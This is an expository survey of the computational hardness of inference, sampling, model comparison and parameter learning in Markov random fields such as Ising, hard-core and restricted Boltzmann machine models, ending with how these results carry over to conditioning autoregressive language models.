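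Sly and Sun start from a graph H with three neighbours per node and replace each node with a switch. Where H has an edge, they connect the left sides of the two switches, and likewise the right sides. Neighbouring switches then tend to take opposite positions, because nodes joined by an edge cannot both be in the set. Each setting of the switches divides the nodes of H into two groups, and its total weight grows with the number of edges of H between the groups. Z can therefore be used to estimate the most edges that any division can cut. Finding this number is the MAX-CUT problem, which is NP-hard to approximate closely even on graphs with three neighbours per node.

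The circuit models are also far above the threshold. If we treat each cycle of r nodes as one switch, we get a hard-core model on the graph of conflicting settings, with $\lambda = 2^r$. In the three-gate example, $\lambda$ is about 17 million, but the model is still easy to predict because its conflict graph is a path.

These theorems apply at a fixed distance above the threshold. *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition* (2026) studies how the running time grows from polynomial to exponential when this distance can shrink as the graph gets larger.

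### Couplings that favour agreement

In a ferromagnetic Ising model, every coupling J is positive or zero, so configurations in which neighbours agree get more weight. Jerrum and Sinclair found an efficient randomised algorithm for estimating Z in these models. It works for any graph and couplings of any strength, provided that any biases all favour the same value.

Redrawing one node at a time is too slow for the ferromagnetic Ising model when couplings are strong. The lecture notes *An FPRAS for the Ferromagnetic Ising Model* point out that almost all nodes are then +1 or almost all are −1, and that changing single nodes takes exponentially long to move between the two kinds of state.

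Jerrum and Sinclair avoid the problem by replacing the sum over node values with a sum over sets of edges. For values $x_u$ and $x_v$ of −1 or +1, the weight of an edge is

$$e^{Jx_ux_v} = \cosh J\,\bigl(1 + x_ux_v\tanh J\bigr).$$

If we multiply these brackets for all edges, each term corresponds to the set A of edges from which we took the second part of the bracket. Summing over all node values cancels every term in which some node touches an odd number of edges in A. In a model without biases, this leaves

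$$Z = 2^n\prod_{e\in E}\cosh J_e\ \sum_{A\ \text{even}}\ \prod_{e\in A}\tanh J_e,$$

where "A even" means that every node touches an even number of edges in A.

A triangle has only two such sets, the empty set and all three edges. With J = 1, the formula gives 8 cosh³(1) × (1 + 0.442) = 42.4. Adding the weights of the eight states directly gives the same number. The two states in which all nodes agree have weight $e^3$ each, and the other six have weight $e^{-1}$ each.

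When all couplings are positive or zero, no term in the new sum is negative, so the terms can be used as weights for a probability distribution over edge sets. A random process that adds and removes edges can sample from this distribution quickly if it may also pass through sets that are not even, with a small penalty to their weight. With negative couplings, some terms become negative, so the terms no longer define probabilities. In the triangle with J = −1, for example, the bracket is 1 − 0.442. In larger graphs, the positive and negative terms can cancel almost completely.

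An algorithm for Z does not immediately give samples, because the usual method of fixing one node after another can introduce opposing biases. Randall and Wilson solved this by writing Z in a third way, and obtained an efficient sampler for every ferromagnetic Ising system. Sampling gives estimates of the covariance between two nodes with additive error. *Approximating Pairwise Correlations in the Ising Model* (2018) adds an efficient algorithm with relative error, which matters for distant pairs whose covariance is tiny.

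The hardness results for restricted Boltzmann machines depend on couplings of both signs. If all couplings are positive and all biases favour the same value, Jerrum and Sinclair's algorithm estimates the partition function Z however large the couplings are.

### Weak couplings of either sign

When a model favours disagreement between neighbours, prediction is easy only if the coupling is weak. For an antiferromagnetic Ising model with the same coupling on every edge, Feng and colleagues list the condition that the weight for disagreement is at most Δ/(Δ − 2) times the weight for agreement. This limit is three times for Δ = 3, twice for Δ = 4 and 1.25 times for Δ = 10. Sly and Sun's theorem shows that the problem is hard beyond this limit if there are no biases. With biases, the exact threshold depends on their size, but prediction is always easy within this limit.

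Another condition, which Feng and colleagues call the spectral condition, allows couplings of mixed sign and nodes with many neighbours. The couplings form a symmetric matrix J with zeros on the diagonal. If the largest eigenvalue of J exceeds the smallest by at most 1 − η, for a fixed η > 0, efficient algorithms can sample from the model and estimate Z, whatever the biases.

For example, suppose all pairs among 300 nodes have the same coupling β. The eigenvalues are 299β and −β, so the condition requires |β| to be less than 1/300, or about 0.0033. If each pair's coupling is instead β or −β at random, the eigenvalues lie roughly between −35β and 35β, and β can be up to about 0.014. Random signs allow stronger couplings, though still very weak ones, because their effects on a node partly cancel.

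### Comparing two models from their parameters

Estimating the distance between two models is at least as hard as estimating the probability that a single node is 1. Suppose v is 1 with probability p in one model, and a second model is identical except that a very large bias forces v to be 0. Every state with v = 0 is at least as likely in the second model as in the first, so the two models' probabilities differ most on the event "v = 1", and their distance is p. In the path a – b – c, where the middle node is 1 with probability 1/5, forcing it to be 0 leaves four equally likely states, and the distance is 1/5.

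In *Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance*, Bhattacharyya and colleagues use a version of this argument with finite parameters. They add an extra node with a strong bias to both models, and in the second model they couple it strongly to v. An efficient method for estimating the distance between two models to within any chosen relative error would then give every node's probability, and from these the partition function Z. Jerrum and Sinclair showed that Z is hard to estimate for arbitrary Ising models, so no such method exists unless NP = RP.

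Feng and colleagues apply the argument to hard-core models above the threshold, where even an additive approximation is hard to compute if its error must shrink in proportion to 1/n.

Below the threshold, an efficient randomised algorithm can approximate the distance between two models with relative error, provided that all nodes are visible and both models use the same graph. The algorithm relies on a link between parameters and behaviour. If the two models' values of λ differ by t at some node, the distance between the models is at least t/5,000. For example, a difference of 0.5 at one node guarantees a distance of at least 0.0001, no matter how large the graph is.

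The algorithm first finds the largest difference between corresponding parameters. If this difference is not too small, neither is the distance between the two distributions, so averaging over samples, as in the previous section, is accurate enough. If the difference is tiny, every state has nearly the same unnormalised weight in both models. The ratio of these weights then varies so little between samples that polynomially many samples give a precise estimate even when the distance is extremely small.

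The link between parameters and distance holds only when all nodes are visible. In the earlier hardness result for a single visible node, the complete models were far apart, but their visible parts were almost identical.

Throughout the region below the threshold, the running time grows roughly as $\Delta n^7/\varepsilon^{5/2}$. With 300 nodes, $n^7$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$, so this algorithm is impractical even though it runs in polynomial time. If Δ is fixed and no λ is close to zero, another version takes about $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ steps. Feng and colleagues also cover the ferromagnetic, antiferromagnetic and spectral cases above, if no node's conditional probabilities come too close to 0 or 1.

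Li and Yang (2026), in *Deterministic Approximation of the Total Variation Distance Between Spin Systems*, give a deterministic algorithm for graphs with a fixed maximum degree. It covers hard-core models whose λ values stay a fixed margin above zero and below the threshold. For Ising models, the two models must have the same coupling on each edge, so they can differ only in their biases.

The ratio of a state's probabilities in two hard-core models depends only on a weighted count of the nodes in the set, so the distance between the models is the average of a known function of this count. Li and Yang approximate the function by a sum of waves. The average of each wave is a ratio of two partition functions, one of which has complex numbers in place of λ. Weitz's recursion still works if these numbers are close enough to positive real numbers. When many of them are not, the contributions nearly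 cancel, so the algorithm can take the average to be zero.

In a model without edges, the nodes are independent and the parameters directly give each node's probability, so nothing is left to predict. Yet Li and Yang recall that computing the exact distance between two such models is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in #P. Efficient algorithms can only approximate the distance.

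The measure of difference also matters. Feng and Fu (2025), in *On approximating the f-divergence between two Ising models*, show that several other measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence common in machine learning, are easy to approximate when both models are easy to sample and count and their conditional probabilities stay away from 0. The χ²-divergence can be hard even then. For two models ν and μ, it is

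$$\frac12\sum_x \mu(x)\left(\frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}-1\right)^2 = \frac12\left(\sum_x\frac{\nu(x)^2}{\mu(x)}-1\right).$$

The terms ν(x)²/μ(x) are proportional to the weights of a third Ising model, which may lie in the hard region even when the first two do not. When each node has three neighbours, the hard region begins where disagreement weighs more than 3 times as much as agreement. If this ratio is 3 in ν and 1.5 in μ, neither model is in the hard region, but the ratio in the third model is 3²/1.5 = 6. Feng and Fu prove that no efficient approximation exists in this case unless NP = RP.

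Some models with hidden nodes are still easy to compare. If the only edges join a single hidden node with k possible values to each of the n visible nodes, the visible distribution is a mixture of k distributions in which the visible nodes are independent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give an algorithm that decides exactly whether two such mixtures are identical, in about $nk^4$ steps when the visible nodes are two-valued. A restricted Boltzmann machine with m hidden nodes is a mixture of $2^m$ distributions with independent visible nodes, so the algorithm soon becomes too slow as m grows.

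### What an inspector could check

All the conditions above concern the graph and the weights, so an inspector can test for them without running the model.

| What to check | Condition | What becomes feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Treewidth | at most a small multiple of log n | exact probabilities, for any weights |
| Degree and λ in a hard-core model | λ below λc(Δ) by a fixed margin | node probabilities, Z and samples, to any chosen accuracy |
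| Signs in an Ising model | no negative coupling and no opposing biases | Z and samples, for couplings of any strength |
| Strength of equal antiferromagnetic couplings | disagreement weighs at most Δ/(Δ − 2) times as much as agreement | Z and samples |
| Strength of mixed couplings | largest eigenvalue minus smallest below 1 by a fixed margin | Z and samples |

Degrees, signs and eigenvalues are easy to compute even for large models. Finding the exact treewidth is NP-hard, but a good approximation is enough. In *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference*, Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite an algorithm that finds a decomposition of width 4w + 1 if the treewidth is at most w, in time proportional to $w \cdot 3^{3w} n^2$. For 300 nodes and w = 2, this is about 130 million steps.

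The sign test should allow for relabelling. Swapping the names of the two values at one node of an Ising model reverses the signs of its bias and all its couplings, but leaves the model essentially unchanged. On a square grid with only negative couplings and no biases, swapping the names at every second node makes all couplings positive. A simple search through the graph finds such a relabelling if one exists. No relabelling makes all couplings positive in a triangle with three negative couplings, because each node has only two possible values and so the three nodes cannot all differ.

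A model that passes one of these tests is predictable in the sense the table gives, though very small probabilities can remain infeasible to compute. A model that fails them all may still be predictable. On the infinite square grid, every node has four neighbours, so hard-core models pass the degree test only up to λ = 1.69, but distant nodes are conjectured to start affecting each other at about λ = 3.796 (Vera, Vigoda and Yang, 2013). The degree test's threshold, λc(4), is lower because it has to hold for every graph with at most four neighbours per node, including the random graphs in Sly's proof.

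## Can samples show which parameters produced them?

Scientists often have to infer unknown parameters from observed outputs. Evolutionary biologists, for example, observe living species, which are the leaves of a family tree, and want to reconstruct the tree and its hidden ancestors. Bogdanov and colleagues report that this is feasible for trees under mild conditions. On general graphs with hidden nodes, however, it can be hard to tell which of two models produced the samples, even when the parameters of both are known.

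### Choosing between two known models

Bogdanov and colleagues call this problem SAMP. The solver receives the parameters of two models, M₀ and M₁, and a list of visible nodes, and can draw any number of independent samples from one of the models. The two visible distributions are guaranteed to be at least 1/3 apart. The solver must, with probability above 2/3, identify which model produced the samples.

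About 40 samples contain enough information to tell which of the two models probably produced them. If we treat 40 draws as one long output, the distance between the models rises from 1/3 to about 0.9. Choosing the model that gives the whole batch the higher probability would then be right about nine times in ten or more. But with hidden nodes each of these probabilities is a long sum, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for SAMP would imply NP = RP. As with DIST, the result holds for two-valued nodes with at most three neighbours.

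The proof starts from a circuit C that satisfies the promise of CKTDIST, so x₁ has the same value b in all its satisfying inputs. Let C₀ be C, and let C₁ be C with its first input negated. If b = 0, x₁ is 0 in every satisfying input of C₀ and 1 in every satisfying input of C₁. If b = 1, the reverse holds. The circuit whose satisfying inputs have x₁ = 0 is therefore $C_b$, and its index is the bit we want to find.

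We use the circuit lemma to turn C₀ and C₁ into models M₀ and M₁, and make only the node for x₁ visible. That node is almost always 0 in one model and almost always 1 in the other, so the distance between the models is at least $1 - 2\cdot 2^{-n}$ and the promise of SAMP holds.

A SAMP solver needs samples from one of the models, and we can't sample either of them. But we know that $M_b$ shows 0 with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$ for either value of b, so we can give the solver 0 for every sample. If it uses q samples, true samples from $M_b$ would have included a 1 with probability at most $q\cdot 2^{-n}$. For n = 100 and a million samples, this is less than $10^{-24}$, so the solver behaves almost exactly as it would with true samples. It outputs b with probability close to 2/3 or higher, and repeating the procedure makes an error as unlikely as we like.

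For example, if the circuit is x₁ AND x₂, then C₁ is (NOT x₁) AND x₂. A string of zeros indicates M₁, so b = 1.

The samples in this proof don't help the solver, since anyone can write down a list of zeros. The only difficulty is determining which set of weights produces zeros. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that a method for reconstructing models from samples should at least be able to distinguish two very different candidates. Imitating the samples is easy, though, because a model whose visible node is always 0 fits them almost perfectly. Theorem 2 shows that matching samples to given parameters is hard, not that the samples' distribution is hard to learn.

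### When the samples come from an efficient process

Bogdanov and colleagues consider an objection to their theorem. In practice, samples come from physical, biological or social processes. If those processes are efficient, a realistic model should be easy to sample, but a model built from an arbitrary circuit may not be. Their problem EFFSAMP therefore adds the promise that a small circuit can sample each model almost perfectly.

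EFFSAMP is still hard if pseudorandom generators exist. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function G that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits with a noticeable advantage. Suppose G turns 100 bits into 101. It has at most $2^{100}$ outputs, which is at most half of all 101-bit strings. A string drawn from the generator is always an output of G, while a uniformly random 101-bit string is an output of G with probability at most 1/2, so the two distributions are at least 1/2 apart.

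Let a circuit take two strings x and y and output 1 if y = G(x). Each x belongs to exactly one satisfying input, so in the matching model M₀ the nodes for y hold the generator's output on a random x. Let M₁ be a model that makes y uniformly random. An efficient algorithm for EFFSAMP could tell which of the two models produced a set of samples. This would break the generator even though the algorithm may use many samples and the definition of a generator concerns only one, because if we replace the pseudorandom samples with random ones one at a time, some single replacement must noticeably change the algorithm's answer.

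In this proof, the solver can know that picking x at random and computing G(x) samples M₀, and that tossing coins samples M₁. Even with these sampling programs, the parameters and the samples, it cannot efficiently tell which model produced the samples.

Theorem 3 gives the result under a weaker assumption. If a randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves EFFSAMP, then CZK = BPP. CZK is the class of problems with computational zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that the answer is yes, but the verifier could have produced an imitation of their conversation alone that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. SZK, from the earlier section, requires the imitation to be nearly perfect even for an observer with unlimited computing power. If CZK = BPP, randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem in CZK without a prover.

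If pseudorandom generators exist, CZK contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP, and differs from BPP. But CZK could differ from BPP even if no ordinary generators exist. In that case, a theorem by Ostrovsky and Wigderson leads to a weaker kind of generator, which also takes a public string a. Every efficient attack on it fails for infinitely many choices of a. Bogdanov and colleagues build one model for each a, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

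### Testing one known model

In identity testing, the solver receives the parameters of a model M and samples from an unknown model M*, with every node visible. It must decide whether the two models are the same or far apart. An engineer faces this kind of problem when checking that a system still matches its specification.

*Hardness of Identity Testing for Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Potts models* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to solve the identity testing problem. If M is easy to sample, we can compare its samples with those from M*. If the parameters of M* are easy to learn from its samples, we can learn them and compare them with the parameters of M.

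When the couplings are strong, both methods can fail. *Lower bounds for testing graphical models* (Bezáková, Blanca and colleagues, 2019) studies antiferromagnetic Ising models with n nodes, at most d neighbours per node and a coupling of strength β on every edge. If βd grows faster than log n, no polynomial-time algorithm solves identity testing unless NP = RP. This holds even if both models are known to have the same β, so that only their graphs can differ.

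With very strong antiferromagnetic couplings, the most probable states are those in which as many edges as possible join nodes with different values, so they are solutions of the MAX-CUT problem. Bezáková and colleagues use this to show that a test that runs in time T on L samples would give a randomised algorithm for MAX-CUT that runs in time of order T + Ln. An algorithm for MAX-CUT has no access to a sampler, so the reduction must supply the L samples itself, as the reduction to SAMP supplied its zeros.

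Blanca and colleagues prove the same kind of result for RBMs with couplings of both signs, no biases and both layers visible. MAX-CUT is trivial on an RBM's graph, because separating the two layers cuts every edge, so their proof relies on the hardness of estimating Z instead. Their theorem holds even if the two models are guaranteed to be either identical or almost as far apart as possible.

Identity testing is feasible for both families if βd is at most a constant multiple of log n. The known algorithm takes time $e^{O(\beta d)}$ times a polynomial, and $e^{\beta d}$ equals $n^c$ when βd = c log n. But when βd = (log n)², $e^{\beta d}$ grows faster than any power of n and is about $10^{14}$ at n = 300.

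Ferromagnetic Ising models are again an exception. Bezáková and colleagues report that Daskalakis, Dikkala and Kamath found an efficient test that works for couplings of any strength, if all biases favour the same value. The test requires the covariance of each pair of nodes under M, which the samplers for these models can estimate.

### Learning the weights without computing Z

The feasible cases depend on an algorithm from *Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights* (Klivans and Meka, 2017). It learns the graph and couplings of an Ising model from samples that show every node, without computing Z.

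The reason is that the probability of one node's value, given all the others, has a simple formula. If $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between nodes i and j, and $\theta_i$ is the bias of node i, then

$$\Pr(x_i = +1 \mid \text{all other nodes}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-2\theta_i - 2\sum_{j} J_{ij}x_j\bigr)}.$$

The formula compares two states that differ in a single node, so Z cancels. If node i has no bias and its only neighbour j has coupling 1, node i is +1 in 88% of the samples with $x_j = +1$ and in 12% of those with $x_j = -1$. We can calculate the coupling from these frequencies. With 300 nodes, too few samples agree on all the other nodes to compare frequencies this way, but we can fit the formula to all the samples at once. Learning the model then becomes n separate prediction problems, one for each node, and every sample provides an example for each problem.

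Klivans and Meka solve these problems with a weighted vote. To predict the value of a given node i, the algorithm creates two candidates for each of the other n − 1 nodes. One predicts that i has the same value as that node, and the other predicts the opposite value. All candidates start with equal weight. After each sample, the algorithm multiplies each candidate's weight by a factor that penalises wrong predictions. The weights of nodes that are not neighbours of i shrink quickly, and the scaled difference between each neighbour's two weights approaches its coupling with i.

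The cost depends on the width λ, the largest total strength of the couplings and bias at any one node. To learn every coupling to within ε with probability 1 − ρ, the algorithm needs

$$N = O\!\left(\frac{\lambda^2 e^{O(\lambda)}}{\varepsilon^4}\right)\log\frac{n}{\rho\varepsilon}$$

samples and about $n^2$ steps for each one. Going from 300 nodes to 90,000 at most doubles the number of samples in this bound. The dependence on λ is exponential because a node under strong influence almost never changes its value. Given the other nodes, each value has a probability of at least $\tfrac12 e^{-2\lambda}$, which is about 0.1% for λ = 3 but only one in a billion for λ = 10. Klivans and Meka cite a lower bound by Santhanam and Wainwright, which shows that any method for learning the graph needs exponentially many samples in λ.

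Some models that are hard to sample are therefore easy to learn. Take an antiferromagnetic Ising model with three neighbours per node, no biases and a coupling of −0.6 on every edge. Each edge gives disagreement $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as much weight as agreement. This ratio is above the limit of 3, so models of this kind are hard to sample from their parameters. But the width is only 1.8. Even when all three neighbours favour the same value, a node takes the other value 2.7% of the time, so a moderate number of samples is enough to learn how it responds to each neighbour.

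Producing a sample requires balancing the influences among all the nodes at once, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The learner doesn't have to do this, because each sample it receives is already a balanced state, so it only has to record how each node behaves in these states. One sample can be enough if the graph is known, has bounded degree and has the same moderate coupling on every edge. *Learning Hard-Constrained Models with One Sample* (2023) recounts that the coupling can then be estimated with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, because each node in the sample serves as an example.

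The circuit models are outside the range of this method. Their zero weights correspond to infinite couplings, and most of their nodes are hidden.

### Exact marginals are not enough

Learning can become hard again if we replace the samples with averages. In a hard-core model on a known graph, the probabilities that each node is in the set completely determine the values of λ (here the weight of a node in the set, not the width). On the three-node path a – b – c, for example, the value for the end node a is

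$$\lambda_a = \frac{p_a}{1-p_a-p_b} = \frac{2/5}{1-2/5-1/5} = 1,$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities of a and b. But Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah (2014), in *Hardness of parameter estimation in graphical models*, prove that no efficient algorithm can approximate the values of λ from these probabilities on every graph, unless NP = RP. They report that Montanari independently obtained similar results at the same time.

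Their proof uses a program for this task to solve the forward problem. To find the nodes' probabilities when every λ is 1, we guess them and use the program to compute the values of λ that would produce them. Where λ is above 1 we lower the guess, and where it is below 1 we raise it. For an isolated node, a guess of 0.2 corresponds to λ = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so we raise the guess towards the correct value of 0.5. This procedure minimises a convex function and converges in polynomially many steps. With the resulting probabilities, we could approximate the number of independent sets, which is hard for graphs with six or more neighbours per node.

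One obstacle is that the program only has to work for probabilities that some model can produce. For example, two adjacent nodes cannot each be in the set with probability 0.6. Checking whether some model can produce a given list of probabilities is NP-hard in general, but Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah show that the check is unnecessary. Near the boundary of the possible region, the values of λ become extreme in a direction that pushes the next guess back inside. The procedure only has to keep each probability above a small positive number.

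The same parameters are easy to find from complete samples if the degree and the values of λ are bounded. When all neighbours of node i are out of the set, node i is in it with probability $\lambda_i/(1+\lambda_i)$, so we can estimate $\lambda_i$ by selecting those samples and counting how often i is in the set. The marginals also determine the parameters, but they don't show which nodes were in the set together, and without that information the calculation becomes hard.

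### Learning with hidden nodes

Trees remain easier to learn than other graphs when some nodes are hidden, and *Learning and Testing Latent-Tree Ising Models Efficiently* (2022) adds to the algorithms for them. For RBMs, the difficulty depends on the signs of the couplings. Bresler, Koehler and Moitra give an algorithm for ferromagnetic RBMs with bounded degree and couplings that are neither too strong nor too weak. It takes roughly $n^2$ steps and a number of samples that grows with log n. It finds a Markov random field on the visible nodes alone that has nearly the same behaviour. It does not recover the RBM's own parameters, because the visible distribution does not determine them.

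The algorithm looks for the visible nodes that share a hidden neighbour with a given node i. It measures how much the average value of i rises when a whole set of other nodes is +1. Choosing the nodes with the highest correlations would fail, because the node most correlated with i may be far away. In a ferromagnetic model, adding a node to the set raises the average value of i by less if the set is already large. Because of these diminishing returns, the algorithm can safely build the set greedily, adding the most influential remaining node each time.

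If couplings can have either sign, hidden nodes can create patterns that no pair of visible nodes reveals. Moitra and colleagues describe a small example with four visible and four hidden nodes. Each visible node has coupling b with one hidden node, a different one for each, and −b with the other three. The visible output x then has probability

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{16}\bigl(1+\delta\, x_1x_2x_3x_4\bigr),\qquad \delta = \frac{\sinh^4 2b}{2\cosh^4 2b-\sinh^4 2b}.$$

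For b = 1, δ is 0.76, and the number of visible nodes with value +1 is even in 88% of the samples. Yet any three visible nodes look like independent fair coins.

Finding such a pattern among many nodes is the problem of learning sparse parities with noise. Among n bits, k unknown ones usually contain an even number of 1s, and the learner must find those k. There are about $1.4\times10^{18}$ sets of 10 nodes among 300, and researchers widely assume that no method is much faster in general than checking every set. Bresler, Koehler and Moitra prove that RBMs whose hidden nodes have at most k neighbours can produce every interaction among up to k visible nodes. Learning such RBMs is therefore at least as hard as finding sparse noisy parities, even with a constant number of hidden nodes. This result covers much simpler models than the circuit construction does, although under a different assumption.

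Moitra and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by changing the goal. In what they call learning to sample, the learner only has to produce new outputs with nearly the right distribution, without finding any parameters. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for Ising models with any arrangement of hidden nodes, if the largest coupling times the largest degree is below 1/2 and the biases are no larger than the largest coupling. For each visible node, the algorithm finds a small set of other visible nodes that predict it well, and then runs Gibbs sampling with these predictions. For large models, its outputs can be paired with true ones so that each pair differs, on average, in at most a small chosen fraction of the nodes.

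For stronger couplings, Moitra and colleagues show that the obstacle is computation rather than a lack of data. An exponential-time algorithm can find parameters that give almost the right visible behaviour from polynomially many samples. But if one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time learner fails on some models, and its outputs differ from the true ones in about half of the visible nodes, as random guesses would.

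### Having both the parameters and samples

Someone who could read the circuit in the parameters of Moitra and colleagues' hard models could easily sample from them. Risteski and Vuong (2026), in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, construct models that stay hard to sample from even given the exact parameters and polynomially many samples. All nodes are visible and the width is bounded, so Klivans and Meka's algorithm can learn the parameters. The difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the coupling matrix is only slightly above 1, the limit below which efficient sampling is possible.

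Risteski and Vuong's construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The construction encodes signature checking in an Ising model, so that a typical sample contains a random message with a valid signature. It then replaces each node with a large group of weakly coupled nodes whose majority represents its value, which brings the model close to the eigenvalue limit. A learner that could produce fresh samples would be forging signatures on new messages, which for this signature scheme would require solving the computational Diffie–Hellman problem, a standard hard problem in cryptography.

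An efficient learner therefore almost always either repeats a message from its training samples or produces a state that the true model would almost never produce. Risteski and Vuong call these outcomes memorisation and hallucination.

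## Does the hardness carry over to neural networks and language models?

A language model's parameters also fix a probability distribution completely, but the model is not a Markov random field. It is an autoregressive model, which writes a text one symbol at a time. At each step, a neural network reads the symbols so far and computes a probability for every possible next symbol. The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps:

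$$P(x_1\dots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1\dots x_{i-1}).$$

If a model outputs 1 first with probability 0.6, 0 after 1 with probability 0.5, and 1 after 10 with probability 0.9, then it outputs 101 with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27.

In a language model, the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network gives every possible token a score, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides the results by their total. That total is a small partition function for the step. With 100,000 possible tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sums of 100,000 terms each, whereas an MRF over the same texts would have a single sum of $10^{5000}$ terms.

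### The four prediction questions

An autoregressive language model normalises its distribution over the next token at every step, so its partition function Z is 1 whatever the weights are. We can sample an output by drawing one token after another, and find the probability of a complete output by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its tokens.

| Question | Markov random field | Autoregressive model |
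|---|---|---|
| Probability of one complete output | hard, because of Z | easy |
| Probability that one chosen symbol is 1 | NP-hard even to within 0.49 | easy with additive error, NP-hard with relative error, #P-hard exactly |
| Distance between two models | NP-hard to tell 1/3 from 2/3 | easy with additive error, #P-hard exactly |
| Drawing a sample | impossible in polynomial time unless NP = RP | easy |

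The entries for an autoregressive model assume that its whole output is visible. We can then estimate the distance between two such models by averaging over samples from the first, as in the formula for hard-core models, and each sample's contribution depends only on the ratio of two probabilities that we can compute. Computing the distance exactly is #P-hard even for models whose symbols are all independent.

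The network directly computes the probability of each possible first symbol. To find the probability that the hundredth symbol is a particular one, we have to add up the probabilities of all the hundred-symbol sequences that end in it. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of T tokens ends in the word "love". With a vocabulary of V tokens, this sum has roughly $V^T$ terms. If the tokens were independent, we could compute the probability from the last position alone, but such a model would write very poor text.

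### Counting solutions with an autoregressive model

The earlier argument about circuits with random input bits also shows why no shortcut for this sum exists in general. Take a Boolean formula F with n variables and build a model that writes n random bits, followed by the value of F on those bits. The network needs about one neuron for each operation in F, since a neuron that fires when at least one of its two inputs is 1 computes OR, and a neuron that fires only when both are 1 computes AND. All $2^n$ settings of the bits are equally likely, so

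$$P(\text{last symbol} = 1) = \frac{\text{number of satisfying inputs of } F}{2^n}.$$

For F = (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃, the satisfying inputs are 011, 101 and 111, so the last symbol is 1 with probability 3/8. This probability rises to 1/2 if the first bit is 1 and drops to 1/4 if it is 0, and after 00 it is zero. The network computes none of these probabilities while generating the first three bits. At each of those steps, it only gives the next bit equal probability of being 0 or 1.

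Suppose F has 40 variables and a single satisfying input. The last symbol is 1 with probability $2^{-40}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-13}$, so a 1 appears once in about 1.1 trillion samples on average. A few million samples would almost certainly contain no 1s, so they would not distinguish this model from one whose formula has no satisfying input.

Computing the probability exactly is #P-hard, because multiplying it by $2^n$ gives the number of satisfying inputs. Estimating it within any constant factor is NP-hard, as before, because such an estimate would decide satisfiability. But estimating it to within an additive error of 0.01 takes only the usual 18,500 or so samples.

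Softmax never produces a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but this hardly weakens the argument. With 40 variables, if the scores of the two possible last symbols differ by 55, the wrong one appears with probability about $10^{-24}$, which is far too small to affect the count.

The formula can also be in the prompt rather than the weights. If a language model can pick random values for the variables and then evaluate the formula correctly, writing out intermediate steps if needed, the probability that it ends with "true" encodes the number of satisfying assignments. To predict that probability, even someone who understood all the weights would have to solve a new counting problem for each formula.

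### Conditioning on the end of a text

If we keep only the formula model's outputs that end in 1, their first n bits are uniformly distributed over the satisfying inputs of F. The circuit construction gives an MRF whose visible nodes have almost exactly this distribution. The hard MRFs are therefore easy autoregressive models conditioned on the last symbol being 1.

The condition also makes predicting one bit hard again. The first bit is 1 with probability exactly 1/2 without the condition, but estimating that probability to within 0.49 is NP-hard under the condition, given the promise that x₁ has the same value in all satisfying inputs. Evidence has the same effect in Bayesian networks. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) point out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that these networks are autoregressive models of fixed-length strings.

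A language model can easily condition on the beginning of a text, such as a user's prompt, because it can continue from there. But many ordinary requests constrain the end of a text or its overall form. For example, a user might ask for a line of exactly twelve syllables or a passage that fits between two given paragraphs.

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that even a condition on length can be hard. Their model writes m random bits and then checks them against a formula. If the bits satisfy it, the text ends at once with an end symbol. Otherwise, the model first adds one of two filler symbols, each with probability 1/2. For the three-variable formula above, the possible texts are as follows:

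| Bits | Length, with end symbol | Number of texts | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfy F | 4 | 3 | 1/8 |
| do not satisfy F | 5 | 10 | 1/16 |

The probability that a text has exactly m + 1 symbols is the number of satisfying inputs divided by $2^m$, so computing it is #P-hard. Exact conditioning on this length means dividing by that probability. Fixing the number of syllables is at least as hard, because every symbol could count as one syllable. Filling a gap before a given ending is also at least as hard, because the ending could be just the end symbol at a fixed position.

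The same table shows that finding the most probable text is NP-hard. If F has a solution, every most probable text contains one, and if it has none, all texts are equally probable and longer. Deciding whether some text of a given length has at least a given probability is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and also in NP. It is in NP because the text itself is a short proof, which we can check by multiplying the probabilities of its steps.

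Pachet and Roy contrast these models with finite-state Markov models, in which the next symbol depends only on a limited summary of the past, such as the previous symbol. In a finite-state model, we can sum over all continuations one position at a time, as we did along a chain of nodes, so conditioning on a length or an ending is exact and fast. A language model's next token can depend on the entire text so far, so merging beginnings that end in the same token could lose information.

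### Why filtering one step at a time gives the wrong distribution

A simple way to enforce a condition is to block forbidden tokens as they come up. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) explains why this distorts the distribution even when the condition is only that the text not contain the word "bad".

Suppose a model begins with A or B, each with probability 1/2. The next word is "bad" with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. Texts without "bad" have a total probability of 0.05 if they begin with A and 0.45 if they begin with B, so A should begin 10% of them. If we only block "bad" at the second step, A still comes first 50% of the time, because the probabilities at the first step don't account for how often "bad" would follow A.

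Rejection sampling discards every text that breaks the condition and tries again. This gives exactly the right distribution, but as with evidence in a Bayesian network, it is too slow when very few samples meet the condition.

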